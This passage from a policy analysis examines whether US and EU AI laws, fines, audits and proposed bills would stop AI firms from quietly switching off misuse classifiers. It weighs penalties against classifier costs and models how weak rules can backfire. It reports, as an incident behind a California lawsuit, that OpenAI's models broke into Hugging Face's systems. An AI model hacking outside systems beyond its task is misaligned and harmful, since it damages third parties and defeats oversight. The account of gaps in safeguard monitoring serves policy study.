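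They were agreeing about the speed of development, and none of these statements committed a company to keep a misuse filter. Amodei also argued that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, allowed, because otherwise projects there would pull ahead. His company's promises to delay likewise depend on what rivals do.

David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that they wanted regulation for their own advantage or were playing election-season politics. OpenAI could answer that it paused some training in August, but that pause was short and followed an embarrassing incident. Slowing down for years while competitors carry on would be much harder.

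*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The talks began after Hassabis proposed such a body in July and before the September statements. If the body's tests covered misuse safeguards, they could give each company better evidence of whether its rivals were keeping theirs. Anthropic and OpenAI both need that evidence to apply their conditional promises.

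## Would present AI rules hold firms to their safeguards?

Present rules make it risky for a large AI firm to switch off a misuse safeguard in secret, but most of the rules let the firm do so openly. Of the main American and European rules, only the EU's AI Act requires developers to reduce the danger of misuse. California's law holds a firm to its own published promises, which the firm can change, and New York's will do the same from January 2027.

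### What each rule requires

| Rule | What a large developer must do | Largest fine | Who enforces it | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Attorney general and Department of Financial Services | From January 2027 |
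| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks from its most capable models | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if higher | European Commission | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| US pre-release access framework | Nothing, but it can let the government examine a model before release | None | Federal government | Since June 2026 |

SB 53 was the first American law on frontier AI safety, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). A framework is a document that explains how a developer will assess and control catastrophic risks.

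Suppose a company's framework promises a bioweapon classifier on every powerful model. If the company quietly switches the classifier off, it breaks the law, and claiming to still follow the framework is a second violation. But the company can delete the promise first, and PolicyRisk explains that it then only has to publish the change and a short reason within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and published its new policy and its reasons, so a law like this would not have stopped it.

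A company faces even less legal risk if its safety framework promises little. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Frameworks may have improved since SB 53 took effect, but the law also gives lawyers a reason to keep them vague, because a breach of a specific promise is easier to prove.

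SB 53 requires large developers to send California officials summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Rivals would like to have this information, but the Legislature exempted the summaries from the state's public-records law, so they won't help Anthropic or OpenAI find out whether a competitor has kept its safeguards.

Amendments signed in March 2026 cut the maximum penalties under New York's law by 90%, from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York and California now both apply their main duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*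 (2026). It could use that power to make frameworks more specific.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a misuse safeguard. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, must reduce that risk, not just describe it. A voluntary code of practice offers one way to show compliance. The code covers biological and chemical weapons, and its examples of suitable safeguards include filtering users' inputs and the model's outputs. A firm could still argue that training its model to refuse harmful requests is enough without such filters. Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the Act.

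The American pre-release framework is officially voluntary. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that an executive order asked developers to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and stated that this was not a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. A developer therefore has good reason to cooperate, though it may not know what the government expects. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

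### Is the fine large enough?

In the inequality from the first section, a firm keeps its safeguard while s + g < pF + r. If we leave out the terms for customers (g) and for liability and reputation (r), the firm keeps its safeguard only if the chance of a penalty, p, is greater than s/F. The table applies this condition to the four estimates of what Anthropic's classifiers cost.

| Saving, as a share of revenue | Chance of a 3% fine needed to deter | $1 million penalties needed to cancel a year's saving |
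|---|---|---|
| 2.7% | 90% | 894 |
| 1.1% | 37% | 358 |
| 0.45% | 15% | 148 |
| 0.18% | 6% | 58 |

A single California penalty is far too small to deter a company of Anthropic's size, even if the company is certain to get caught. It would be about the right size to deter the smallest firm that faces the law's main duties, since a developer with revenue of $500 million would save $900,000 a year by dropping a classifier that cost 0.18% of revenue.

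The EU's fine could deter a firm from dropping a cheap classifier, but 3% of annual revenue is the maximum. If a firm expected a fine of 1%, the chance of detection would have to rise to 45% to deter it from dropping even the classifier that costs 0.45% of revenue. The firm also keeps saving money until someone notices. Two years without the most expensive classifier would save 5.4% of a year's revenue, more than the maximum fine.

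The cap is also a percentage of the previous year's revenue, so it lags well behind the current revenue of a company growing this fast. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was about $4.5 billion, so the Commission could have fined it at most about $135 million in 2026. The older classifiers could have cost up to $447 million in the first six months of 2026 alone. If Anthropic's fourth quarter matches its third, the cap for 2027 will be about $1.5 billion.

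On the other hand, the fine is a share of worldwide revenue even if the firm weakens its safeguards only in Europe. Suppose a firm earns 20% of its revenue there and switches off the most expensive classifier only for European customers. It saves 0.54% of its total revenue, so an 18% chance of the full fine is enough to deter it.

The prospect of gaining customers by dropping a safeguard could easily change these results. If dropping the 0.45% classifier also brought in new business that added profit equal to 1% of revenue, the chance of detection needed to deter the firm would rise from 15% to 48%.

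### Lawsuits and withdrawn models

SB 53 allows a separate penalty for each violation, so the total fine for dropping a safeguard would depend on how a court counts violations. For a year without a promised classifier, the maximum would be $1 million if the court treated the whole year as one violation and $365 million if it treated each day as a separate one. The larger figure is higher than three of the four savings estimates.

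Older laws may be a bigger threat to AI firms than SB 53's penalties. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, whose models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses it of making deceptive safety claims. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that OpenAI also faces a class action under California's computer-fraud law.

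California acted fairly quickly, announcing a formal investigation in August and serving a subpoena in September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). But it was investigating a public break-in with an obvious victim, and a missing bioweapon filter might not lead to such a visible incident for years.

Withdrawing a model can cost more than a fine. Anthropic's withdrawal in June lasted 19 days. A firm that sold nothing for that long would lose 5.2% of a year's revenue, almost twice the highest estimate of what classifiers cost. Anthropic presumably lost much less, because customers could use its older models and its revenue more than doubled that quarter. The European Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

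Business customers might also leave a firm after a scandal, and losing about 3% of its revenue that way could cancel out even the highest saving from dropping its safeguards.

### Missing the features that worked

Tankers' ballast tanks were easy to see, and power stations' sulphur emissions were measured continuously, with an automatic penalty for any excess. Present AI rules have few of these features.

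| | Running safeguard visible to outsiders? | Continuous reporting to a regulator? | Independent checker? | Automatic penalty? | Power to keep a model off the market? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | No | Not required | No | No |
| EU AI Act and code | No | No | Usually, but the firm can choose it | No | Yes |
| US access framework | No | No | Yes, the government | No | Yes, in practice |
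| White House accord | No | No | Yes, but the firm hires it | No | No |

Continuous reporting seems feasible for at least part of the problem. Each quarter, a developer could report how many exchanges its models handled and how many its classifiers screened. A regulator could treat any exchange without a record as unscreened, much as the sulphur programme treated missing data. At Anthropic, comparing the two totals might have revealed within a quarter that contractors' exchanges were going unfiltered, provided that the count of all exchanges came from a separate system, such as the one that tracks computing. The comparison would show whether a classifier was on, but not how well it worked.

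The White House accord relies on auditors instead. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed with President Trump to set up four layers of control: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The controls are supposed to cover biological and chemical threats as well as hacking. The accord created no legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding".

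In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will hire the auditors themselves, an arrangement that produced lenient audits in Gujarat.

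The accord's internal team has a different weakness in that managers can ignore it. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, would see more than an ordinary auditor. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily. They could check which version of a classifier is running, how many dangerous requests it misses and whether it covers every route into the model. But an evaluator who depends on the company for access may hesitate to criticise it, and Anthropic can end a voluntary arrangement.

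Government testing institutes don't depend on the company for income. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test leading models, but neither can block a release on its own authority. They could also test safeguards from ordinary customer accounts, though this would have missed the lapse that affected Anthropic's contractors. Using both institutes and embedded evaluators is therefore better than using either alone.

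### The bills before Congress

Three serious bills would go further than present rules, though none was law in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
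| Binding federal safety standards | No | Approval needed before release | Yes |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Overrides stronger state laws | No | No | No |

Giving a regulator the power to block a model would work much better than a $1 million penalty. A firm that sells a new model every few months would have to show each time that its safeguards worked, and it would lose sales until it did. The firm could still weaken a classifier after approval, so the regulator would have to keep checking.

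The SAFE AI Act has the strongest checks, but most of its measures would start only 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, and developers would have replaced their models several times by then. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. That rule is better suited to cases like the Hugging Face break-in than to cases where a customer deliberately gets help with a weapon.

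AI firms' own proposals give mixed evidence about whether they want a binding rule. In June, Amodei set out Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which would require developers to hire at least one independent evaluator and publish regular risk reports. In October, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. Even a firm that wants a rule to bind its rivals would prefer one that places little burden on the firm itself.

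### When a weak rule lowers safety

A rule that applies to the wrong company can also make a product less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that makes a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it, for example for hospitals. The developer decides how much to invest in performance and safety, then the specialist adds its own investment, and the two share the revenue. Regulation sets a minimum safety level for one or both.

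This simplified version uses invented numbers and leaves out performance. Each unit of safety in the final product brings each company $10. A company that adds x units pays x² dollars, so each additional unit costs more than the last.

| | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5 | 5 | 10 | $75 | $75 |
| Final product must reach 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | $90 | $9 |
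| Developer must reach 7, final product 14 | 7 | 7 | 14 | $91 | $91 |

Without a rule, each company adds 5 units of safety, because a sixth would cost it $11 and bring in only $10. The rule in the second row makes the product less safe than it was without a rule, even though it requires less safety than the companies were already providing. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 9 units whatever happens, so it stops investing in safety and leaves all the work to the specialist.

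In the third row, the rule forces both companies to invest more, and both make more money. Each had previously ignored the revenue its safety work brought the other. Without the rule, the companies face a prisoner's dilemma. With it, each can invest without worrying that the other will do less.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rules backfire in this way whenever two conditions hold: costs are quadratic, as they are here, and both companies would invest in performance and safety without a rule. A rule on the developer alone never backfires in their model. They assume that companies obey the rules and that safer products earn more. The second assumption is the weaker one for bioweapon filters. If customers pay nothing for a filter, companies in the model would not invest in it without a rule, so a weak rule could not reduce their investment.

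SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's duties for powerful models all apply to developers, so they mostly avoid this problem. PYMNTS's *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe* notes that American states have otherwise focused on companies that use AI in areas like employment and healthcare. A rule that required only the hosts of open-weight models to filter conversations would be closer to the second row. Developers might then put less work into refusal training, and anyone who downloaded the model would get weaker refusals and no filter.

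### Objections to mandatory safeguards

The most serious objection is that nobody can measure how well a classifier works as reliably as they can measure sulphur in a chimney, because a classifier that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) similarly argues that tests show only the minimum a model can do, and that real users may get more out of it. A regulator can still require that a classifier runs on every exchange, stops known attacks and doesn't get worse between releases. Those requirements would catch a firm that removed its classifier, and some that weakened it, but they couldn't establish that the classifier was good enough.

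A mandate could also lock firms into a poor method, and a badly worded mandate would have ruled out Anthropic's cheaper probe system. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argues that policymakers should encourage developers to keep revising how they manage risk, instead of choosing between detailed rules and waiting for the methods to mature. This is a good argument for letting firms choose their safeguards, but the same flexibility lets them weaken their frameworks. A law could let firms change methods only when testers found the new method at least as protective as the old one.

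Mandatory testing would cost small firms a larger share of their revenue. If an audit cost $5 million, a developer with revenue of $500 million would spend 1% of its revenue on it, while Anthropic would have spent about 0.015% of its revenue at its early 2026 rate. California and New York deal with this by exempting smaller developers from most duties. But attackers could also use a dangerous model released by a small company. Instead of exempting small developers, a government could pay for their audits.

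The $500 million threshold also leaves out some developers of open-weight models, because a company that gives its models away may earn little from them. Companies that only host other people's models may fall outside these laws too, since they apply to firms that train models. The AI Act covers open-weight models with systemic risk, and it applies to foreign developers that offer their models in Europe. The Commission could order such a developer to withdraw its model, but it couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded.
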